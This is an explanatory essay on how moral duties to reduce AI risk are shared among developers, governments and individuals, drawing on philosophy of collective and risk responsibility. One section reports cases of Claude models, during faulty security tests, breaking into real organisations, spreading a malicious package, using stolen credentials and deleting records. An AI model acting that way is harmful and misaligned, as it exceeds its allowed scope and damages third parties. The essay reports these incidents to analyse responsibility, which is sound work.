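# Do companies and governments bear more responsibility than individuals for reducing AI risks?

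## What does it mean to be responsible for a risk in advance?

Moral responsibility for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) includes both blame for past harm and a duty to prevent future harm. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about how companies, governments and private individuals should share the duty to prevent harm. Private individuals here are people acting as users, consumers or citizens, rather than in a job at an AI company or in government. A common view is that companies and governments bear more of this duty. Its defenders argue that these organisations create the risks, have the knowledge and money to reduce them, or gain from the technology.

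A case from the end of 2026 involves a company, a government and an individual. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, delayed its next frontier model (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay again if progress by January did not satisfy him. The US government could also step in. In June its officials had asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model, and OpenAI did so, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further,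 with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models. The individual is a Claude subscriber, whose monthly fee is a minute part of the revenue that funds the next model.

Nobody has yet done any damage with the delayed model, but it still makes sense to ask whether the company must wait longer, whether Congress must pass one of the bills, and whether the subscriber must cancel or write to her representative.

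### Seeing to it

Being responsible for a risk in advance is a form of forward-looking responsibility. Much of the literature uses a definition from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. In *Responsibility beyond control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) say that an agent has forward-looking responsibility for a state of affairs when the agent has an obligation to see to it that it comes about. The state of affairs can be that something doesn't happen, such as that no criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers.

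Van de Poel and Sand take the meaning of "seeing to it" from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who breaks it into three tasks. The agent must satisfy himself that some process is at work that will bring the result about, check from time to time that it is still running as it should, and alter or replace it when it no longer looks likely to succeed. Anthropic's staff therefore need safeguards that they have good reason to trust, a routine for testing them, and a readiness to change their plans when the tests go badly, which may include holding back a release. They do not have to stop every attempted break-in by hand.

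An agent can do all of this and harm can still occur. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for the safety of its passengers. She has to see that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. If she does this and passengers die because a terrorist attacks a bus she could not have protected, she has still fully met her responsibility. If she had hired untrained drivers, she would have failed to meet it even if every bus had arrived safely by luck, because she would not have seen to the passengers' safety.

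Being responsible for a risk in advance requires only modest control. On van de Poel and Sand's account, the agent must know at least one workable process that leads to the result, and must be able to supervise it well enough to secure the result under normal circumstances. No one can demand a guarantee under all circumstances. An AI developer therefore still has this responsibility even though nobody can promise a harmless model. A subscriber is in a different position because she can neither test nor alter the model.

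People can choose to take on more responsibility than others can demand of them. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. It would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for making the streets safe, because she has no power to install speed bumps. That job belongs to the civil servants or the city council. But if they fail to act, she may take it on herself, organise her neighbours and run for the council, which would give her the control she lacked. Doing so is usually admirable but optional. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it comes closer to being obligatory when the problem is urgent, when she has unusual abilities to deal with it, or when she has some prior connection to it.

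### From duty to blame and back

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to praise or blame for something that has already happened, and its conditions are stricter than those for forward-looking responsibility. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017), a study of who should look after the safety of a proposed bacterial sensor for meat packaging, lists the five conditions that engineering ethicists typically use: the agent acted freely, did something wrong, could have foreseen the outcome, had the relevant capacities, and helped to cause the result. A forward-looking duty doesn't require the agent to have already done wrong or helped to cause the risk, so a government can have a duty to protect its citizens from an AI model it had no part in building.

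Still, people often acquire the second kind of responsibility by failing in the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses the example of a ship's captain. Before the voyage, he is responsible for the ship's safety. If it is wrecked, people hold him responsible because they think he might have prevented the wreck by taking his duty more seriously. Responsibility for a past event can also give someone a new duty. Suppose a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. He could hardly have avoided it except by staying outside, and the owner may not blame him at all, yet most people think he now owes her some recompense.

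Suppose an AI company releases a model with safeguards it knows are weak, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The company had a duty to prevent this and is now open to blame. That blame creates new duties to withdraw or repair the model and to help the hospital. If the company neglects those duties, it is open to blame again.

The two kinds of responsibility are still distinct, because they belong to different points of view. Van de Poel and Sand observe that a judgement about forward-looking responsibility is always made as if the outcome were still open, even when the person judging knows how things turned out. An investigator trying to establish in 2028 what Anthropic owed the public in November 2026 has to ask what its managers could have supervised and changed at the time, regardless of whether the release later went well.

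### Moral duty and legal liability

All of this concerns moral responsibility, which is only loosely tied to law. *The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021), the paper that did most to frame the question for individuals, begins by setting aside both legal responsibility and the much-discussed problem of whom to blame or fine when an autonomous machine goes wrong.

The law is sometimes stricter than morality. Under strict liability, a court holds a person accountable for certain harms even if she could have done nothing to prevent them. A car-hire contract can similarly make a driver pay part of the repair bill for an accident that was not his fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart denied that legal punishment should depend on how wicked a person is. In his view, the law gives people a reason to act in socially responsible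 ways, provided they are able to choose how they act. Legislators might for that reason make AI developers pay for damage that no amount of care would have prevented, and paying would not show that a developer was morally at fault.

The law sometimes demands less than morality does. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe were still proposals in early December 2026. If a company has a moral duty to hold back a dangerous model, it has that duty whether or not any of these proposals becomes law.

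### Four meanings of "greater"

The claim that companies and governments have greater responsibility than individuals can mean at least four things, and people who agree on one may disagree on another.

Bearing more responsibility can mean contributing a larger share of the money and effort needed to reduce a risk. It can also mean having a more demanding duty. Goodin's three tasks demand much of a company that has to test a model against skilled attackers for weeks, and little of a customer who only has to avoid misusing it.

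A third meaning concerns who must act first. In the traffic example, the city council must act first, and the worried neighbour has a reason to step in only if the council fails. Someone who holds that AI companies must act first may think that governments have a back-up duty that is just as demanding if the companies fail.

The last concerns excuses, such as ignorance or pressure from others, which often reduce blame. Not knowing what a model could do is a fair excuse for most subscribers but a poor one for the company that trained it, because the company could have found out. Strict liability is the extreme case, in which no such excuse counts.

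An actor can have greater responsibility in one sense and less in another. Congress might, for example, have taxpayers fund the safety testing of new models and developers carry it out. Taxpayers would then bear more of the cost, while developers would have the more demanding duty and fewer excuses for doing it badly. Someone who argues that companies should pay a larger share of the cost therefore needs a separate argument that they must act first.

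Empirical work on AI has not always separated these senses of responsibility. Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how responsible various actors are for addressing a range of risks. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study of large companies, the definition of responsibility behind that scale combined how much the actor should lead efforts against the risk, how far it has the special skills or resources needed, and how much it causes the harm. Only the first is a duty, closest to the sense of coming first, while the other two are possible reasons for assigning a duty. An expert who gives a company a 5 might mean that it should lead, that it has the skills or resources, or that it caused the problem, so the scores can't show whether causing a problem is a good reason for having to lead.

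### Which risks

AI risks range from existing harms to catastrophe. Persson and Hedlund mention biased algorithms and loss of privacy at one end and threats to humanity's existence at the other. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* adds mass surveillance and damage to democratic processes. Saeri and colleagues' survey covers 24 risks, including malicious use.

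Forward-looking responsibility matters more toward the catastrophic end of this range. After a biased hiring program has turned people away, a court can order compensation and the firm can correct the program, so blame and repair are still useful. After a catastrophe that kills most people, few would be left to compensate and perhaps nobody to pay them, so responsibility for such a risk is almost entirely a matter of who has to act beforehand.

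### Principles from climate ethics

People can agree that someone should prevent a harm and still disagree about who should do it. Van de Poel and his co-authors make this point in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a book on responsibility in large groups, and suggest that one could pick whoever is best placed to act. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is too quick even for someone who cares only about results, since the best-placed actor may have something more valuable to do with the same time. Distributing responsibility therefore requires some further principle.

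Writers on AI took theirs largely from the ethics of climate change, where states and philosophers have argued for decades about who should cut emissions and who should pay. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists have largely settled on three principles, under which those who caused the problem, those who are wealthy, and those who have benefited should each pay in proportion. Persson and Hedlund carried the wider climate discussion over to AI, reasoning that it had already produced a large literature with a direct bearing on policy. They worked with five principles:

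- Effectiveness: place responsibility where it will best achieve the aim.
- Equality: share responsibility equally, or share it so that the risks and benefits of AI end up more equal.
- Desert: give responsibility to those who deserve it because of something they have done or are doing.
- Need: let vulnerability to the effects of AI decide who carries responsibility, or whom its distribution should protect.
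- Ability: give more responsibility to those with more knowledge, money, control or political influence.

Benefit, one of the three climate principles, is not listed separately among the five, though other writers on AI use it. Persson and Hedlund asked what each principle would imply for AI, without trying to establish which one is correct. They concluded that effectiveness, desert and ability all seem to favour giving more responsibility to companies, nations and institutions than to individuals.

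They acknowledge a weakness in borrowing the principle from climate policy. Climate policy deals largely with a mess that people have already made, so "you made it, you clean it up" clearly applies. Guiding AI development is mostly about harm that may never occur. When they wrote in 2021, they could describe AI development as in its infancy. There is more to clean up now, but the hacking that Anthropic's delay is meant to prevent is still in the future, so a principle designed for past emissions needs some adjustment before it applies.

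Their approach also puts states, companies and individual consumers in a single scheme of distribution, much as money moves between all three in wages, prices and taxes. They admit that it is hard to compare what a state can do or deserves with what a consumer can do or deserves. The approach also assumes that companies and states can have obligations.

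## Can a company or a government have moral duties of its own?

Anthropic can literally owe the public more than an individual subscriber does only if an organisation can have duties. Nobody doubts that the people who run Anthropic have duties. The dispute is over whether the company has any duty beyond theirs, and how to interpret the comparison with a subscriber if it doesn't.

Philosophers often approach this question through disasters. In 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, and almost two hundred people died. According to Christian List's *Group Responsibility* (2019), an inquiry found very bad safety standards at the ferry's operator, Townsend Thoresen, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

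List believes that companies can be responsible, but he points out that the gap alone doesn't show that this company is, because some harms are nobody's fault. He imagines an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians that causes a stampede, although the pedestrians, the police and the local government have all behaved properly. The ferry company might be equally blameless. To show that it is at fault, one has to explain what an organisation is and how it could do wrong.

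### How an organisation can act

Peter French, an influential defender of corporate responsibility, started by distinguishing a crowd, which is only the people in it, from an organisation, which can keep its identity as members come and go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists three features that French thought make an organisation a suitable bearer of responsibility. It has procedures for choosing actions rationally, enforces stricter standards of conduct on its members than the wider community does, and has defined roles that give people certain powers.

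French called the core of this arrangement an internal decision structure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, it consists of an organisational chart and rules for telling the company's decisions from the personal decisions of the people on the chart. A research director who tells a friend over dinner that a new AI model ought to wait is giving her own opinion. If she says the same thing as chair of the release committee, and the committee votes to wait, the company has postponed the model. Under these rules, an observer can describe what several people did as one act of the company, done for the company's reasons. French first concluded that corporations were full moral persons with the same rights as human beings. He later called them "moral actors", but still held that they act intentionally and can be responsible.

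One objection is that companies seldom make decisions the way their charts suggest. List and his frequent co-author Philip Pettit have a more general test that doesn't depend on a chart. An agent is anything that represents the world, has aims, and acts on those aims in light of its representations. Even a thermostat passes, since it registers the temperature of a room, has a target and switches the heating on or off. An AI developer passes far more easily. It keeps records of what its models can do, pursues revenue and perhaps safety, and revises its plans when the records change.

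A sceptic may answer that people merely talk as if companies had beliefs and aims. List replies that economists explain the behaviour of firms, and some scholars of international relations explain the behaviour of states, by treating them as agents. He argues that if a science cannot explain something without assuming a property, we should presume that the property is real, as we do with physical forces. Someone who thinks that a detailed enough description of the employees would explain everything the firm does will not accept this argument, because they deny that the assumption is needed.

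Agency is not enough for responsibility, because many animals have it and nobody holds them responsible for anything. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control what it chooses. Whether a company can make and follow moral judgements depends on its design. A developer whose safety committee can stop a launch is better able to do so than one whose committee can only give advice. If the ferry company lacked suitable procedures, it should not have run a ferry. List suggests that the law could refuse an operating licence to powerful organisations in high-stakes fields until they show that they have such procedures.

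Control is the hardest condition, because people carry out everything a company does. List argues that an agent has control when it could have chosen otherwise and its own intention made the difference to what happened. Suppose a company decides to hold back a model and an engineer cancels the scheduled release. A colleague would have cancelled it if she had been ill, but nobody would have if the company had decided to go ahead. The company's decision therefore made the difference, even though an engineer carried it out.

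List and Pettit argued that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this incomplete, because it may be true but doesn't explain what a group's control is. Later writers, including Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver, have tried to explain it by saying that an organisation is in control when it is sensitive to reasons and acts on them. On this view, a company that postpones a launch because its safeguards look weak has control. Pettit makes a related argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with and hold to their word.

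### A decision that no director supports

A company's judgement can differ from that of the people who run it. For example, an AI developer might have three directors and a rule that it will release a model only if its safeguards work, its staff can detect misuse, and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The board votes on each condition separately, and the three results determine whether the company releases the model.

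| | Do the safeguards work? | Can staff detect misuse? | Do the benefits outweigh the remaining risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes, under the rule** |

The company releases a model that all three directors think it should withhold. They would have rejected the release if they had voted on it directly. List uses the same pattern of votes in an example where three judges decide a contract case, and the defendant loses although every judge thinks he should win.

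Suppose criminals then misuse the model. An investigator who looks for directors who favoured releasing it will find none. The example shows that a company can hold a position that none of its directors holds, so a list of their opinions about the release would not reveal what the company had decided. It doesn't prove that the company bears responsibility that nobody inside it shares. The directors could all see where the votes were leading, and any of them could have asked the board to stop and reconsider. They may also have chosen the voting procedure or left it in place.

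### The case for looking only at people

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, denies that corporations can be morally responsible. He holds that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving their own body. A company can do neither, because it has no mind or body. When a company causes harm, Velasquez assigns responsibility to individuals according to their part in making, carrying out or overseeing its policy. He accepts that the company itself may still have to compensate the victims.

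His test is hard to apply to ordinary office work. The executive who plans a release may never touch the system that performs it, and the technician who operates that system may know little about the plan. In a large company, it can be hard to find one person who originated the whole act.

Kirk Ludwig's account of group action in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) handles this better. He argues that when people say the US Supreme Court ruled on a case, they mean that each justice contributed to the ruling in their role as a justice, and that there is no further agent called the Court. Any responsibility a group has must therefore consist entirely of its members' responsibilities, "with none left over for the group per se". Ludwig also argues that because a group changes its behaviour only when its members change theirs, blaming a company would be pointless if it implied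 nothing about what any of its members had to do.

Tracing responsibility to a group's members doesn't mean dividing it among them. Ludwig imagines ten men who beat another man to death, each landing the same number of equally hard blows. If responsibility were proportional to contribution, each man would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and they could all reduce their guilt by getting more people to join in. Ludwig concludes that each man is fully responsible for the death.

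Ludwig's argument does not show that a junior engineer is as responsible for a misused AI model as if she had built and released it alone. The ten men shared an intention to kill. Ludwig extends his argument to harms that a group foresees without intending, but his cases concern past harm, and he sets aside hierarchy, authority and the delegation of tasks, which are the features that most distinguish a company from a gang.

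List responds that a group's actions belong to the group, much as a person's actions belong to the person and not to her visual cortex. He agrees with Ludwig that individuals may also be responsible: managers for carrying out the group's decisions, directors and shareholders for authorising them, and founders for how they designed the organisation. Unlike Ludwig, he thinks these individual shares may add up to less than the group's responsibility.

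Comparing the duties of companies and private individuals makes sense on either view. If List is right, an AI developer can literally have greater duties than a subscriber. On Ludwig's view, that claim is shorthand for saying that the people who run and staff the developer have greater duties, because of what they do there, than they would if they only used its products.

Persson and Hedlund think that organisations most probably cannot be responsible in a deeper sense, since they are not conscious and cannot form preferences of their own. They still assign responsibility to organisations, because companies can in practice act much as individuals do, the law already treats them as responsible, and people commonly talk about what a government or a retailer has to do.

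Treating companies as responsible is useful, which is a good reason to keep doing it but isn't evidence that they are responsible. Ludwig makes a similar point about the gang in his example. If the only reason for holding each man fully responsible were that anything less would encourage collective murder, none of them would in fact be fully responsible. The pragmatic position is easier to defend if "the company must test its models" is taken to mean that the people who run it must arrange their work so that the testing happens.

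### Does a duty need less than blame?

Much of the case against group responsibility concerns blame. Critics ask how a company could have a guilty mind or a bad will. A duty to prevent future harm is forward-looking and may not need either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forward-looking responsibility is meant to distribute moral labour, so the group has to be a purposeful agent that can act in the world and take responsibility for making things happen, but it doesn't need a collective mind.

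Organisations are well placed to do the kind of supervising Goodin describes. An AI developer may do it better than any one person could, since it can keep records after employees leave and have staff on duty at night. Goodin argued that some responsibilities, such as providing for the poor, belong to the state because coordinated action is the only realistic or the most effective way to fulfil them.

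There must still be some requirements for having duties, since a dam prevents floods but has no duty to do so. Gunnar Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, examines the principle that only moral agents have obligations. Moral agency seems to require some self-control and a basic capacity for moral thought. Many philosophers believe that companies and states meet this standard. Björnsson focuses more on groups that don't, and he tests the principle on strangers at a beach.

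In Björnsson's example, the wind begins to carry fifteen children on air mattresses out to sea. Three of them have a parent on the beach. Each parent could swim out and save one child, or any two of the parents could launch a lifeboat and save all fifteen. The three adults plainly seem to have an obligation to save all the children, although none of them could do it alone and they have no leader or way of making decisions as a group. Björnsson argues that this obligation rests on moral demands on each adult. To support this, he changes the case so that the boat looks leaky and each parent may reasonably choose to swim for his or her own child. Once morality no longer demands that the parents try the boat, the group is no longer obligated to save everyone.

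A single AI developer has the organisation that the adults on the beach lack. The industry as a whole is more like those adults than like a company, because it has no board that can commit every developer to a safety standard. If the industry has a duty to adopt one, that duty has to come from demands on each developer, such as to propose a standard or to join one that others have proposed.

A government can have moral duties of its own too, though its branches may work against each other. A legislature can order the testing of AI models and then give the regulator no money for it. But a state can keep a commitment after the people who made it have left. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a university department agrees to supervise a student's dissertation, then loses the two professors who were going to do it, and no one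 left is willing to take over. The department has broken its commitment, and it is partly at fault because it had no plan for replacing people who leave. A state that lets its AI testing lapse whenever its experts resign is at fault for the same reason.

An agent that neglects a duty is normally open to blame, so it would be strange for an organisation to have duties if it could never deserve blame. Neta Crawford, who writes about armies, suggests a kind of blame that suits organisations. She thinks a military organisation can be morally bad because of its rules of engagement or its choice of weapons, although it makes no sense to call it guilty in the sense of having a tainted soul. A fitting punishment, in her view, is to make it apologise, make amends and change. For an AI developer, the change might be a new rule about who can approve a release, and preventing the next harm would require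 the same change.

### Who ends up paying

Every burden on an organisation eventually falls on people. If a regulator fines an AI developer, shareholders may receive less, staff may lose bonuses or jobs, and customers may pay more. If a government sets up a testing agency, taxpayers fund it. It can therefore look misleading to say that companies and governments should carry a burden so that individuals don't have to.

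The objection is strongest against punishment. The United States Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because a few of them misbehaved. According to the encyclopedia, this damages morale and mostly fails to achieve its aims. Feinberg thought a whole group could sensibly accept liability for the faults of a few where its members' fortunes are closely bound together, as in some clans, but modern companies rarely have that kind of solidarity. A receptionist who loses her bonus because executives hid a test result has reason to feel that she, like the sailors, is being punished for what others did.

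Preventing harm is different, because asking people to bear part of the burden doesn't imply that they did wrong. A customer who waits six weeks for a safer model and a taxpayer who helps fund a regulator both lose something, but neither is being punished. These burdens should still be shared fairly, and the people who decide how to share them have a duty of their own. An executive can pay for extra testing by cutting dividends, raising prices or dismissing staff, and she can't justify her choice simply by saying that the company had to pay.

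How much a member can fairly be asked to bear depends partly on how freely she belongs to the group. Jan Narveson, a philosopher generally sceptical of collective responsibility, holds that responsibility is greatest in groups people can choose both to join and to leave, and smallest in groups where they can choose neither. A shareholder in a listed company can usually sell within minutes. An employee chose her job but may find it hard to leave. Most citizens were born into their state, and leaving is expensive and sometimes impossible.

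The political theorist Avia Pasternak nevertheless defends passing some of a state's burdens to its citizens. In her view, people who willingly take part in their state share responsibility for what it does, and may owe part of the cost of a policy even if they opposed it. This doesn't apply to people whose state forces membership on them, as dictatorships often do. Her argument concerns the cost of past wrongs, where the case for charging ordinary citizens is hardest. If it succeeds there, asking the citizens of a democracy to pay for a regulator should be easier to justify.

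Individuals therefore still bear the burden of a duty assigned to an organisation, but assigning it there changes which individuals bear it and how. The subscriber pays a slightly higher price, while the developer's staff have to do the testing and its directors have to give up revenue if the tests go badly.

### The problem of many hands

In a large company, it can be hard to say whose job it is to prevent a harm. Philosophers call it a problem of many hands when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome even though no individual in it meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose one team at an AI developer builds a filter against dangerous requests, another tests it against last year's attacks, and a manager sets the launch date after reading a short summary of the results. Each does competent work, but nobody asks whether the new model makes new attacks possible.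 Because the work is divided this way, no one feels responsible for preventing a disaster, and if one happens, investigators find no one whose mistake seems large enough to explain it.

Votes can scatter responsibility in a similar way. If nine members of a committee of twelve vote to launch, each can truthfully say that the launch would have gone ahead without her. List mentions a better test, under which a person helps to cause a result if her contribution is a necessary part of some set of contributions that is enough to produce it. A majority of twelve is seven, and each of the nine votes belongs to some group of seven that would have fallen short without it, so all nine members helped to cause the launch.

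That test can identify contributors after the event, but prevention requires someone to oversee how the teams' work fits together. In the filter example, nobody had the duty to compare the tests with the new model's abilities. A company that gives this duty to a named person, with the time and authority to carry it out, has partly solved its problem of many hands. Executives should decide who has the duty, because they control the division of labour. An executive who leaves such a gap has failed in her own duty, even if every team below her did what she asked.

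### What engineers and executives owe

Persson and Hedlund have also considered the duty of AI experts, meaning researchers, programmers, designers and other professionals with first-hand technical knowledge. They base this duty on the experts' greater ability to affect the technology and on their position, since experts both build AI systems and advise policymakers. The people involved in AI development whom Hedlund and Persson interviewed also saw influence as an important basis for responsibility.

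Persson and Hedlund's main example is a programmer who writes a recommendation algorithm for a social media company. As the company wanted, the algorithm keeps people on the site by showing them more of what they already like. As a side effect, users see fewer opposing views, and democratic debate suffers. The programmer is reckless if she knows of this risk and goes ahead without good reason, and negligent if she doesn't know but should have. They conclude that experts may have to look for such effects even when no manager has asked them to.

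They recognise that one programmer, such as a freelancer who supplies a small piece of code, may be unable to foresee the effects of the whole system. They therefore suggest that the duty to foresee harm falls on AI experts as a profession, whose members together know far more than any one of them does. But the profession can use this knowledge only if its members share it, and AI experts are much less organised than the staff of a single company. Björnsson's reasoning about the beach applies here too, so the profession's duty has to rest on demands on its members, such as telling colleagues what they have found and warning the public when a danger is serious.

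In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told the US Senate and the European Parliament that the company's leaders knew its algorithms amplified division and had misled the public about it. She had come to believe that trying to fix the problem from inside was futile. Persson and Hedlund see her disclosure as taking forward-looking responsibility. They also credit Twitter for commissioning research on its own algorithm and announcing that it amplified the political right more than the left.

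Whistleblowing can cost an employee her income, and Persson and Hedlund don't settle how much she must sacrifice for the common good. The answer surely depends on her position. An engineer who can't postpone a launch can still send a written report that the tests were inadequate to someone who can. The executive who receives it has a harder duty, because she can postpone the launch but has to answer to the shareholders if she does. Subscribers can't act on the report because they never see it.

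## Does creating a risk bring a duty to reduce it?

Developers make AI models and customers only use them, which is the most direct reason for asking more of developers. Persson and Hedlund treat it as a matter of what the creators of risk deserve, but the argument can do without desert:

1. Exposing other people to a serious risk needs a justification, even if the harm never comes.
2. Anyone who exposes others to such a risk owes them an effort to reduce it, unless it is one that people accept from each other on fair terms.
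3. The more risk an actor creates, the more effort or money it owes.
4. AI developers create far more risk than private individuals do, and the public has not accepted it on fair terms.
5. AI developers therefore owe more of the effort and cost of reducing AI risks.

The same reasoning covers a government that builds or uses risky AI itself.

This risk-based principle differs from the climate principle that those who caused a problem should pay, known as "polluter pays" or the contribution principle. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* ties "polluter pays" to past events, so that principle requires damage and proof of how much each party caused. The risk-based principle requires neither, but it needs some estimate of what might happen.

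Suppose two companies run the same security test on an AI model, and the test is badly sealed off from the internet. One company's model gets online and wipes a hospital's records. The other company's model doesn't use the open connection. Under "polluter pays", the first company owes the hospital a great deal and the second owes nothing, but both have the same reason to seal the test before they run it again.

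Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases from that year, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They also ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.

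An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on attacking. Anthropic owes less compensation because the model happened to stop, but it has the same duty to make the next test safe.

Under the contribution principle, someone would have to divide responsibility for the damage between the partner that built the tests and the company whose models ran in them. A duty to prevent the next break-in is easier to divide, because each can secure what it controls. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It also accepts that its models should behave properly even when a partner's precautions fail.

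### Risks that come to nothing

A sceptic can reject the first premise. If a company exposes people to a danger and the danger passes, they are no worse off than before, so it is hard to say what the company did to them.

Few people judge recklessness only by its result. A transport director who hires untrained drivers has done wrong even if none of them has an accident. So has someone who throws a brick off a tall building without looking, even if the pavement below is empty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adds that judging an act only by its result doesn't help someone who must decide before anyone knows the result.

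The duty to reduce a risk seems to depend on what an actor has reason to believe at the time, even if the danger turns out not to exist. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists were unsure whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, as the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). Three physicists studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but their report called for further work. The test went ahead anyway. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then and would have been reckless not to check.

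These cases don't explain why a risk that never leads to harm is still bad for the person exposed to it. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that the risk reduces her autonomy by taking away safe options. He compares it to traps laid along a path, which stop a walker from using the path safely even if she stays at home and never hears about them. But Oberdiek concedes that an unnoticed risk may change neither her body nor her experience, and a reviewer at Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, thinks the risk then "limits" her only metaphorically.

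The reviewer may be right about risks that nobody notices. But people notice many risks, and these burden them even if no harm follows. A hospital that buys extra protection against AI-assisted hackers has spent the money whether or not the hackers attack.

The risk-based principle doesn't depend on Oberdiek's theory, because it concerns what an actor must do before any harm occurs. Someone who denies that a risk is itself a harm can still agree that a possible harm is a reason to reduce the risk. But that reason seems to apply to everybody, and the argument works only if the creator of the risk owes more than a bystander. Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk through the actions of others, which other considerations can sometimes override, would explain the difference. A company that runs a badly sealed test exposes people to a risk, while a stranger who fails to fix the test does not.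 Anyone who sees no moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it will reject this distinction and give the duty to whoever can reduce the risk most easily.

### The terms on which people expose each other

Everyone exposes others to some risk. A driver, for example, raises the chance of death for every pedestrian in town. If each person had a right against all risk, almost any activity would violate somebody's rights, which Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012), in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*, call the problem of paralysis. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore looks for principles that respect the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them.

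Häggström notes that crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. An obvious remedy is to ignore risks below some cut-off, but the philosopher Robert Nozick saw that a theory of rights has trouble justifying any particular cut-off. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights just as stealing a fortune does. A theory that makes no exception for tiny thefts has no obvious basis for making one for tiny probabilities.

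Philosophers have therefore looked at the terms on which one person exposes another to risk, the most familiar of which is consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no. Häggström contrasts the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was deciding whether to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people.

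If they all had to agree, each would have a veto, and large projects of any kind would stop. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no such consent in 2025. Accepting a developer's terms of service doesn't provide it, since a subscriber can agree to risks to herself but not to her neighbours. The organisations that Claude broke into had not given permission either.

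Another test is reciprocity. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) proposed that courts settle accident cases by comparing the risks the two parties impose on each other and asking whether the person who caused the injury had an excuse. Two ordinary drivers expose each other to about the same danger. A firm that stores explosives beside a village exposes the villagers to a danger, but they pose no comparable danger to the firm, so under this test it should pay for the damage if the explosives go off.

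By this test, AI developers are more like the explosives firm. A subscriber who uses a model to draft letters exposes its developer to no comparable risk. Two rival developers might expose each other to similar risks. They would then owe each other little, but both would still have a duty to the public.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity in itself. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are spread. If the villagers had knowingly built their houses beside the explosives to get cheap land, their claim against the firm would look weaker, even though they would still impose no risk in return. In the break-ins, avoidability and reciprocity both favour the victims. Anthropic and its partner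 could have checked the connection, but the victims could not have known that a test was under way.

Benefits matter most in Hansson's account, which he develops by testing a series of rules. The first allows a risk whenever its total benefits outweigh it. Under that rule, a factory could endanger its neighbours' health if the rest of Sweden profited enough. Requiring that each exposed person gain more than they risk would protect the neighbours, but it would also prohibit driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip.

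Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. One person may drive if others may drive too. People may also exchange different risks. For example, people who live with one factory's pollution may buy the products of another that pollutes someone else's air. But these exchanges could still leave one class doing all the dangerous work for little benefit while another lives safely and well, so his final rule allows exposure to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

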